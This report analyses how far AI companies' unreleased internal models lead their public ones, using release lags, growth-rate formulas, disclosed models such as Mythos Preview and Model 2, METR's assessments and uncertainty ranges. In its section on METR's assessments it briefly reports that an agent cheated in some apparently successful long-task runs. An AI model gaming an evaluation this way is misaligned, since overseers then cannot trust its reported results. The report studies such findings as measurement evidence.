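Developers also differ in how long they hold their models. Suppose company A takes five months to release a model and company B takes one. If their internal models are equally good, the public is one month behind, because it can use B's. If B's internal models are three months behind A's, the public is four months behind A, because B needs three months to match A's model and one more to release its own, which is still sooner than A's release. The general rule is to add each developer's distance behind the leader to its own release lag and take the smallest total. One company's long hold therefore adds little to the hidden capability gap if a close rival releases quickly.

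A change in release frequency can also distort the growth rate. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One of its four ways of charting the frontier avoids this by drawing a sloping line between successive records instead of a flat one, and its main conclusions held under all four. In the continuous model, releasing every two months instead of every six shortens the mean delay by two months. At 15 points a year, this gives the public a one-time gain of 2.5 points. If the change happened within a year, public growth for that year would look like 17.5 points while the gap was shrinking.

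### When the lag changes

Let internal capability rise steadily at g points a year, and let the lag L(t) change over time. Public capability is then P(t) = I(t − L(t)), and its growth rate is:

public growth = g × (1 − L′)

L′ is the change in the lag per unit of time, so a lag that grows by three months in a year has an L′ of 0.25.

If internal capability rises 20 points in a year while the release lag grows from two months to five, the public sees nine months of progress in those twelve months, and the public frontier rises 15 points. The true gap at the end of the year is 20 × 5/12, or 8.3 points. Multiplying the public growth rate by the new lag underestimates it at 6.25 points. An outsider who still assumed a two-month lag would estimate 2.5 points.

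In such a year, public progress would slow by a quarter, which could easily be mistaken for a slowdown in AI research, while the gap grew from 3.3 points to 8.3. If developers stopped releasing models altogether, the lag would grow by a month every month, so L′ would be 1 and public growth would be zero. The formula would then give a gap of zero, even though the actual gap was widening at the full internal rate.

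A shrinking lag instead makes the formula overestimate the gap. If the lag fell from five months to two over the year, the public frontier would rise by 25 points, and the formula would give a gap of 4.2 points when the true gap was 3.3.

Dividing the public growth rate by 1 − L′ corrects the error, but this requires reliable estimates of the lag at the start and end of the period. The few cases with known dates suggest that the long-run bias is small. If the typical lag was six months when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and three and a half months in June 2026, it shrank by 2.5 months over 39 months. Epoch AI's public growth rate of 14 points a year would then correspond to about 13 points a year inside the companies. A sudden hold on releases in a single year would cause a much larger error.

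Slowing a release widens a company's gap, while pausing training stops its internal frontier so that public models can catch up. OpenAI did both in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, and it paused some other model work. If a company delayed both training and release by the same amount, its gap would stay the same.

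### When progress speeds up inside

The capability gap can also widen while the lag in calendar time stays fixed. A participant in the early-2025 forum exchange on release lags pointed out that the gap could grow a great deal this way once AI sped up AI research.

Suppose the lag is four months and internal growth suddenly doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. For the next four months, the public receives only models from before the change.

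| Months after the change | Internal gain | Public gain | Public gain above the old trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 7.0 points |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 9.3 points |
| 6 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 9.3 points |
| 9 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 5.8 | 9.3 points |

The gap has fully doubled before the faster progress shows up in the public trend. Even then, outsiders could not immediately tell it from ordinary scatter. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model reaches about 6 points above the trend line, and a public model on the new path would stay within that range until about nine months after the change.

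A gradual speed-up causes a similar error. If internal growth rose evenly from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months, the gap at the end would be 8.6 points. An estimate based on the public frontier's exact current slope would be 7.8 points, while one based on the old average of 14 points a year would be 4.7. Most of the second estimate's error therefore comes from averaging over old data, and only a little from the lag. A shorter fitting window would reduce the error but make the estimate less stable.

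The acceleration of 2024 shows how hard it is to date such a change from public data. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its own index to April 2024 and a smaller, 40% speed-up in METR's task horizon to October. It considers the two consistent, but they are six months apart, which is longer than the four-month lag used here.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the strongest evidence that internal progress has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's index, described earlier, has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

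Anthropic estimated its earlier growth at 13.6 points a year on its own index. With a four-month lag, that rate gives a gap of 4.5 points. The gap rises to 5.9 points if growth is 1.3 times as fast, and to 13.6 points if it is three times as fast.

According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The cause matters for the hidden gap because a one-time improvement in methods would raise the growth rate once, whereas help from AI could increase with each new model. For now, most of the help comes from people using models as assistants. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development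 Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

Zvi notes that Anthropic had given a lower figure six weeks before METR's report, estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under that policy.

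Other measures look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the company's own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. However, the share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

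Staff estimates have risen fastest. In April 2026, respondents to an internal Anthropic survey reported an average fourfold productivity gain. Employees later reported a gain of about sixfold with Mythos 5 and, in October, about twelvefold with the best internal model. METR called the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also objected that the report overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

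Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. That is a strong assumption about code quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Doubling each researcher's output also may not double the pace of progress, because experiments still need time on the company's chips.

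Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line through its earlier models, within the margin of error. One forum participant took this to mean that Mythos Preview, then already in internal use, had not sped up research enough to matter. But Opus 4.7 is a weak test because it scored below Mythos Preview and so was not Anthropic's frontier model.

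A more serious difficulty is that Epoch AI's public index, which includes all developers, still rose at a steady 14 points a year up to September 2026. If a speed-up began in October 2025 and the lag was four months, the index should have risen faster from about February. This may be because Anthropic was partly catching up. Its Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had about 154. A company that starts four points behind and draws level within a year gains 18 points while the frontier gains 14, so it appears to speed up by 1.3 times even if the industry's pace hasn't changed. The catch-up would not account for all of METR's estimate, but it makes Anthropic's rate a poor substitute for the rate of the whole internal frontier. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together, which gives a four-month gap of about 6.5 points, is better to use.

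### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, the gap could keep widening even at a constant lag. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when this would happen. They ask how strongly today's algorithmic efficiency affects the rate at which new improvements arrive, and find two routes. Past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. It also produces more capable models, which help to find the next improvements. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration is self-sustaining when:

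(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new progress) > 1

If the company adds no researchers or chips, progress keeps speeding up when the value is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the outcome depends on the second term.

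Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the sum passes 1 if each extra point on the ECI raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reported gains among AI engineers. Over a five-point gap, 9% a point compounds to a 54% increase in productivity, while 15% a point would double productivity. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but see signs that the return per point is rising.

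This is compatible with METR's finding. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors ask whether progress would accelerate if no inputs were added, but Anthropic has kept adding them. AI can therefore double the pace of research for a time even if the loop cannot sustain itself. The 9% also depends on the kind of self-reported gains that METR treats with caution. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is lower and the threshold is further away.

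Several shortages could weaken the loop. Choosing experiments may still require human judgement, and running them takes computing power that better models do not supply. High-quality data could also run short. METR saw no sign that any of these shortages would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in its conclusion.

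Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. Models might improve quickly at optimising AI training but slowly at most economically valuable work. The hidden gap could then grow large in AI research but stay modest elsewhere, which would fit Model 2's much larger lead on Anthropic's research test than on its general index.

Better data would settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their labs, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR has proposed a way to measure how much automation speeds up a developer's internal progress. Repeating it at several companies would show whether Anthropic is typical.

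### Why lags may lengthen or shorten

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the results in 2026. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about public release, six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government action.

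| Reason to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over rivals | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised outside uses | 4 |
| | | Knowledge leaks out anyway | 3 |

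These counts measure how often participants gave a reason, not how much weight they put on it. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team used an AI model to sort participants' positions, and a single researcher devised the categories of reasons. These limitations make the study more useful as a list of mechanisms than as a forecast.

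The argument about rivals gets stronger as models get better at research. If each index point raises productivity by 9%, a company that sells its best model is also selling its competitors a research tool. Limited computing power is another reason to keep a model internal, because chips that are answering customers' requests can't run experiments. A former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so internal use could be worth more than sales. Choosing between the two is even harder when a model is expensive to serve, as Mythos reportedly was.

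A company may delay or withhold a model because it fears rivals will distil it. If the company sells only a smaller distilled model instead, that product's release lag is a poor measure of the gap between the company's best model and its best public one.

Safety holds have no fixed length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Another specialist told Axios that the length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Developers also differ on whether a pause is needed. In the same week that OpenAI paused some work, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

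Companies' need for money is the main pressure towards shorter lags. A startup founder in the interview study thought people overestimated the chance of secret models, because companies must show growing revenue to raise about $20 billion a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The faster revenue grows, the more sales a company gives up by delaying a better product. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors would want to see those sales.

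The effect of competition is less certain, because it encourages a company to release before a rival does but also makes a private research tool more valuable. The pressure to release is probably stronger for ordinary products, which lose value once a rival matches them. The incentive to keep a model private is stronger if it speeds up AI research, and such a model is also the most likely to cause a safety hold. The average lag of released models could therefore get shorter while the delay for the strongest models, which determines the hidden capability gap, gets longer.

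## Comparing the conversion with internal models that were later disclosed

Developers have since described a few previously internal models, which can be used to check the conversion. For each model, the gap predicted from the lag and the public growth rate can be compared with the gap observed in the developer's test results. Few of these comparisons are straightforward, because most disclosures lack either a start date or a score in the same unit as the prediction.

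### Claude Mythos Preview on the index

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of the conversion, because Anthropic published both a date of first internal use and a full set of test results. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, 42 days after that date. At the public growth rate of 14 index points a year, the predicted gap is 1.6 points. The predicted task horizon is 1.3 times as long as the best public model's, or 1.4 times with the 89-day doubling time.

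Anthropic described the model as a "step change". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, argued that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Both can be right, because Anthropic was comparing the model with its own earlier ones and Marcus was comparing it with the whole industry. Epoch AI's trend line passes through about 159.6 on 7 April. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scores 155.0. A model on the industry's trend line would therefore have scored 4.6 points higher than Opus 4.6, only two months after its release. A gain of that size normally takes about four months.

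Anthropic's index suggests a slightly larger jump. According to thezvi, the company's August 2026 Risk Report shows its Opus models on the line extrapolated from earlier scores and Mythos several months of progress above it. If "several" means at least three, Anthropic's earlier growth rate of 13.6 points a year would put Mythos Preview at least 3.4 points above the line. The two months since Opus 4.6 would add 2.3 points at the same rate, making the total jump from Opus 4.6 at least 5.7 points.

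Both figures are at least about three times the prediction. Part of the difference is because Opus 4.6 was not necessarily the best public model in April, so the hidden capability gap was probably smaller than Anthropic's own gap. Timing explains most of the rest. A developer that improves by 5.7 points every five months grows at about 14 points a year. If it holds each new model for 42 days, the gap is 5.7 points during those days and zero for the rest of the cycle, for an average of 1.6. On 7 April the model was still hidden from the general public, so 5.7 points was a better forecast for that day than the average.

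thezvi reports that Anthropic does not think AI assistance produced the jump to Mythos Preview. If that is correct, the jump was a single large step, and its size does not justify using a higher growth rate for later models.

### The choice of public model

The observed gap depends heavily on the comparison, as the individual benchmark scores below show. The scores come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. SWE-bench Pro asks a model to fix problems in real software projects, USAMO is the proof-based United States mathematics olympiad, OSWorld tests how well a model uses a desktop computer, and CharXiv asks questions about charts in scientific papers.

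| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in percentage points | Increase in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 3.1 times |
| USAMO | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 55 times |
| OSWorld | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 | 1.5 times |
| CharXiv, with tools | 78.9% | 93.2% | 14.3 | 3.7 times |

Most of Anthropic's 55-point gain on the olympiad, which looks like the most dramatic evidence of a hidden leap, brought it level with a rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already public, scored 95.2%, one mark out of 42 below Mythos Preview's 97.6%. On OSWorld, including GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 6.9 points to 4.6.

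These scores also allow a rough check of the index prediction. On the furniture benchmark described earlier, one index point was worth about 0.2 in log-odds. If the same rate held here, a gap of 1.6 points would predict a gain of 0.32. That is between the gains over GPT-5.4, which were 0.26 on OSWorld and 0.72 on the olympiad. It is below all three gains over Opus 4.6, which were 0.38 on OSWorld, 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro and 4.0 on the olympiad.

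This is weak support for the conversion, because nobody has established how much log-odds scores on these benchmarks rise per index point. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose 0.67 per index point. At that rate, the gain of 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro would represent less than 2 index points, but at the furniture benchmark's rate it would represent almost 6. Testing the prediction properly requires a record of how public models improved on the same benchmark.

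In cybersecurity, the gap lasted longer than the release dates suggest. Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as that older model on them. The general release on 9 June therefore did not give the public the hacking skills that Anthropic's staff had been using since February. The conversion to 4 index points covers only the 105 days between those two dates.

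### The horizon test

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Multiplying 12 hours by the predicted ratio gives 15 hours with a four-month doubling time and 17 hours with an 89-day doubling time. METR's estimate doesn't confirm the conversion, because METR had too few tasks that the model usually failed and would have reported the same result if the true horizon had been 100 hours. This lower bound can only contradict predictions below 16 hours, and 15 is too close to count as a failure.

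The starting figure is no more certain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the predictions for Mythos Preview run from about 6 to 92 hours. Almost any horizon METR might have measured would have fallen inside that range. A better test would be to run both models on the harder tasks METR introduced in November 2026, although by then Mythos Preview had been out of date for months.

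### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models up to 15 July and describes two that it had not released. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic calls it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios reports that staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

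Model 2 has no release date, so its lag is censored, and predicting its gap requires a substitute for the lag. One option is the time since the public last received a comparable model. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, on 9 June, 36 days before the end of the period that the Risk Report covers. At 14 points a year, the predicted gap after 36 days is 1.4 points. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index.

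The method is too imprecise to expect agreement this close. Staff must have used Mythos 5 for some time before its launch, and the interval would be longer if it were counted from that unknown date. If they had started two months before the launch, the prediction would be 3.7 points. The standard four-month lag gives 4.7 points, three times the observed difference. The public comparison is also uncertain, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June. If the suspension was still in force on 15 July, the best public model was probably weaker than Mythos 5 and the true gap was larger than 1.5 points.

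The index may also be a poor measure of Model 2. thezvi suspects that Anthropic did not train the model in the full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. The lead was much larger on CoBench, the company's own research test. CoBench measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of technical problems that arose at Anthropic and that its staff eventually solved.

| Model | CoBench score |
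|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points above Mythos 5, which is more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to the 85% level. But Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, so scores on this test do not always rise with each release. Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This makes the test more sensitive to new abilities, but it exaggerates any later model's lead over Mythos Preview, because the problems that both could solve no longer count. Outsiders cannot compare Model 2's lead with a prediction, because the test is private and has no public growth rate.

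Anthropic's Risk Report expresses less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than earlier reports did in theirs, because the company's most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. This saturation is a worse problem for an internal model than for a public one, because outsiders cannot look for harder tests that would distinguish it from its predecessor.

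Anthropic and METR disagree about how fast progress was when Anthropic built Model 2. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold, which a model crosses when automation has doubled the pace of progress, and the company judged that it had not reached that point. After seeing a private version of the company's risk report and other internal data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Doubling the growth rate to 28 points a year would raise the 36-day prediction to 2.8 points, further from the observed 1.5. The index result alone therefore gives little support for a doubling by July, although METR had much more evidence than that one score.

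### METR's assessments of internal models

METR has examined unreleased models in two larger exercises. In February and March 2026 it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published its first Frontier Risk Report on them. The assessment used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

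According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the internal agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Examples include finding security weaknesses, making programs run faster and rebuilding existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

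"Weeks" and the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 are different kinds of measurement. A horizon reflects results across a mixed set of tasks, while the projects that take weeks are examples from the kind of work that suits AI agents best. METR also found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Comparing the two figures directly would put the internal models 11 months ahead, because two working weeks are about 80 hours, almost seven times the 12-hour horizon, or 2.7 doublings at four months each. A fair test would instead give the same projects to the best public model, which might complete some of them too.

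The second exercise ran from August to October 2026 and covered only Anthropic, including Models 2, 3 and 4. It comes closest to directly measuring the internal frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the growth rate on Anthropic's index, which is useful because the conversion assumes that the public growth rate applies inside the company.

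That assumption appears to fail for Anthropic. As Zvi points out, including the newest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to 1.9 times, or from 23 to 26 points a year. Over twelve months, the higher rate adds almost 3 points more than the lower one. An estimate based only on the models in the Haiku card would therefore have placed Anthropic's internal models too low, even after allowing for the acceleration.

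The size of the error is less certain than its direction. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. For a four-month lag, those values give gaps of 5 and 13 points. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4 times, when it included models from every developer, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, in which case the index understates an Anthropic model's lead over another company's public model.

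Better access did not remove the uncertainty. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the redacted material would let others check the conclusions but would probably not show conclusively how far ahead the internal models are.

### OpenAI's pretraining scores

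On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed a different measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's internal perplexity scores for its models after pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next token, so a lower score is better. Its logarithm is the prediction error, or loss, that researchers also use to measure algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI calculates perplexity on text and code that it has kept out of the training data.

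GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is a further step ahead.

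The conversion would have failed badly on this scale. At the end of 2025, the public record showed almost no improvement in nearly three years, so the growth rate was close to zero. The conversion would therefore have estimated almost no gap, whatever the lag, just before the largest fall in loss since GPT-4. Over the same three years, the ECI rose strongly because OpenAI was improving its models through post-training and longer reasoning, so a gap can be undetectable in one unit while it grows in another.

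OpenAI attributes the sudden improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. This fits the earlier point that training runs can stay the same size for years and then jump. An outsider who knew about OpenAI's new data centres might therefore have expected a large gap even though the trend in released models showed none.

The measure ignores post-training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. These problems matter less when the internal and public models belong to the same family, as GPT-6.2 and its successor presumably do.

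Even an exact difference in loss would not show which abilities the internal model has gained. The Free Press Journal reports Pachocki as saying that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

OpenAI's own gap also differs from the hidden capability gap. Willison (2026) wrote on 17 November that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. The public could already use Fable 5.2, so part of OpenAI's next improvement may only match what was available elsewhere.

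### Unreleased models in mathematics

The most striking claims about unreleased models come from mathematics. Mills says that a mathematician at Anthropic relied on an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with implications for how prime numbers are distributed that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its model in October 2026, many of them with proofs in a form that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors.

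According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Important results began to appear only after it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and they then came one after another in a single internal discussion thread. The fall from GPT-4's score to 0.76 is 0.15, about twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This moderate drop in loss separated a model that produced little of note in mathematics from one that answered long-standing questions.

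If the proofs are correct, they are strong evidence that the internal models are excellent at mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because a proof doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. Companies are also more likely to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail to solve, and they can let a model work on one problem for far longer than a customer could afford. Measuring the gap would require giving the best public model the same problems, tools and budget.

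Public models may catch up quickly in some mathematical work, since Fable 5.2 rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem almost nine times as fast as an earlier research version of Claude. But rewriting a known proof is a different task from finding a new one, and the research version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis may be a later model.

Mills also gives the broadest description of the gap, drawn from unnamed sources inside and outside the two companies. They told her that recent progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, although no internal model yet surpasses people in virtually every field. People who use these models are better placed than anyone else to compare them with public ones. But her sources were also arguing about whether to release the models or even to stop training new ones, and the most alarmed may have been the most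 willing to talk.

At METR's growth rate, the description of the unreleased models as "far more powerful" is at least plausible for Anthropic. If the internal frontier was 1.5 points above Mythos 5 in mid-July and then rose by 26 points a year, it was about 11 points above Mythos 5 when Mills published her article on 24 November. That is a large lead, but the public already had a newer model, Fable 5.2, which had come out two weeks earlier. There is no published score for the internal models to compare with Fable 5.2.

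Both companies told Mills about changes that will affect later comparisons. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, which would widen the gap. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, which slows progress in its internal models as well as its public ones.

### Predictions and observations

The table includes one older case, OpenAI's o1-mini on the day before its release in 2024. The table uses the public growth rate at the time of each disclosure and assumes a lag of four months where the true lag is unknown. The cases are not a random sample. Anthropic had to explain its decision to withhold Mythos Preview because the model was unusually strong, while less remarkable internal models usually disappear without an announcement. The large gaps at the top of the table may therefore be unusual.

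| Internal model | Predicted gap | Observed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 2 points, from an assumed four months at 6 points a year | At least 6.6 points over the best public model | Prediction much too low, because reasoning models broke the trend |
| Mythos Preview, index | 1.6 points, from 42 days | About 5 to 6 points over Opus 4.6, estimated from trend lines | Too low for that day, but consistent with an average over time |
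| Mythos Preview, task horizon | 1.3 to 1.4 times, or 15 to 17 hours | At least 16 hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6 | Consistent, but the test could not have detected a larger gap |
| Model 2, index | 1.4 points, from 36 days; 4.7 points, from four months | 1.5 points over Mythos 5 | Fits the shorter interval, whose starting date is doubtful |
| Model 2, CoBench | None, because no public growth rate exists | 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 | No test possible |
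| Internal models at four developers, February to March 2026 | 4.7 points or 2 times the horizon, from four months | Some software projects that take people days or weeks | No test possible without the same tasks for public models |
| Anthropic's models up to October 2026 | Growth at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year | Growth 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 | Earlier rate probably too low; no gap measured on a single date |
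| OpenAI's successor to GPT-6.2, log-perplexity | Close to zero, from the trend up to GPT-5.2 | A further improvement on GPT-6.2 | Prediction failed, because the trend had changed |
| Unreleased models used for mathematics | None, because the date of first use is unknown | Proofs of open problems | No test possible |

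## How uncertain the estimate is

Outsiders don't know the exact lag or growth rate, so an estimate of the hidden capability gap needs a range as well as a central value. The ranges are easiest to combine as logarithms, because multiplying two quantities adds their logarithms and dividing them subtracts their logarithms.

### Combining the two ranges

Suppose the lag has a median of 3 months and a 90% range of 1 to 9 months, and the doubling time of the task horizon has a median of 4 months and a 90% range of 2.5 to 6.4. Each range extends further above the median than below it, but the ratio to the median is the same in both directions. For example, the lag's upper end is three times the median and its lower end is a third of it. A lognormal distribution, in which the variable's logarithm follows a bell curve, has this shape and rules out negative lags.

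The number of doublings N is the lag L divided by the doubling time T:

ln N = ln L − ln T

If the two inputs are independent, so that a long lag is no more likely in times of fast growth than in times of slow growth, the variances of the logarithms add:

Var(ln N) = Var(ln L) + Var(ln T)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

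σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

| Quantity | Median | 90% range | σ of the logarithm | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 3 months | 1 to 9 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 85% |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 2.5 to 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Doublings | 0.75 | 0.23 to 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 100% |

The last range runs from the median divided by about 3.3 to the median multiplied by about 3.3, where 3.3 is e^(1.645 × 0.73). In terms of horizon, the best internal model can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the best public model can, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 5.6 times.

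Combining the extremes of lag and doubling time would give too wide a range, from 0.16 doublings (shortest lag, slowest doubling) to 3.6 (longest lag, fastest doubling). Each extreme has only a 5% chance of being reached, so the chance of reaching both at once is 1 in 400.

The same method works for index points, where the lag is multiplied by the growth rate. For effective compute, the lag is an exponent, so the method applies to the logarithm of the ratio.

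### Which data would narrow the range

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the lag. If researchers learned that the doubling time was exactly 4 months, the range would shrink only a little, from 0.23–2.5 doublings to 0.25–2.25. If a developer disclosed that the lag was exactly 3 months, the range would shrink to 0.47–1.2. A few published dates of first internal use would therefore help more than a more precise estimate of the growth rate.

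The lag contributes more of the estimate's variance than the doubling time does because it spans a larger factor, 9 compared with 2.6. If better records narrowed the lag to between 2 and 4.5 months, the doubling time would contribute 57% of the variance, and further work on lags would reduce the uncertainty less.

Growth rates can also become less certain. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If it is unclear which rate will hold over the next few months, the growth rate is uncertain by a factor of seven. For this measure, the growth rate would then contribute more uncertainty than a lag known to within a factor of four.

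People disagree about which rate will hold. gw (2026), a forum participant, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the fall was mostly a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had been waiting for it. If so, the fast rate should end when the backlog runs out. gw presents this as the explanation that others need to disprove, but doesn't claim it is certain.

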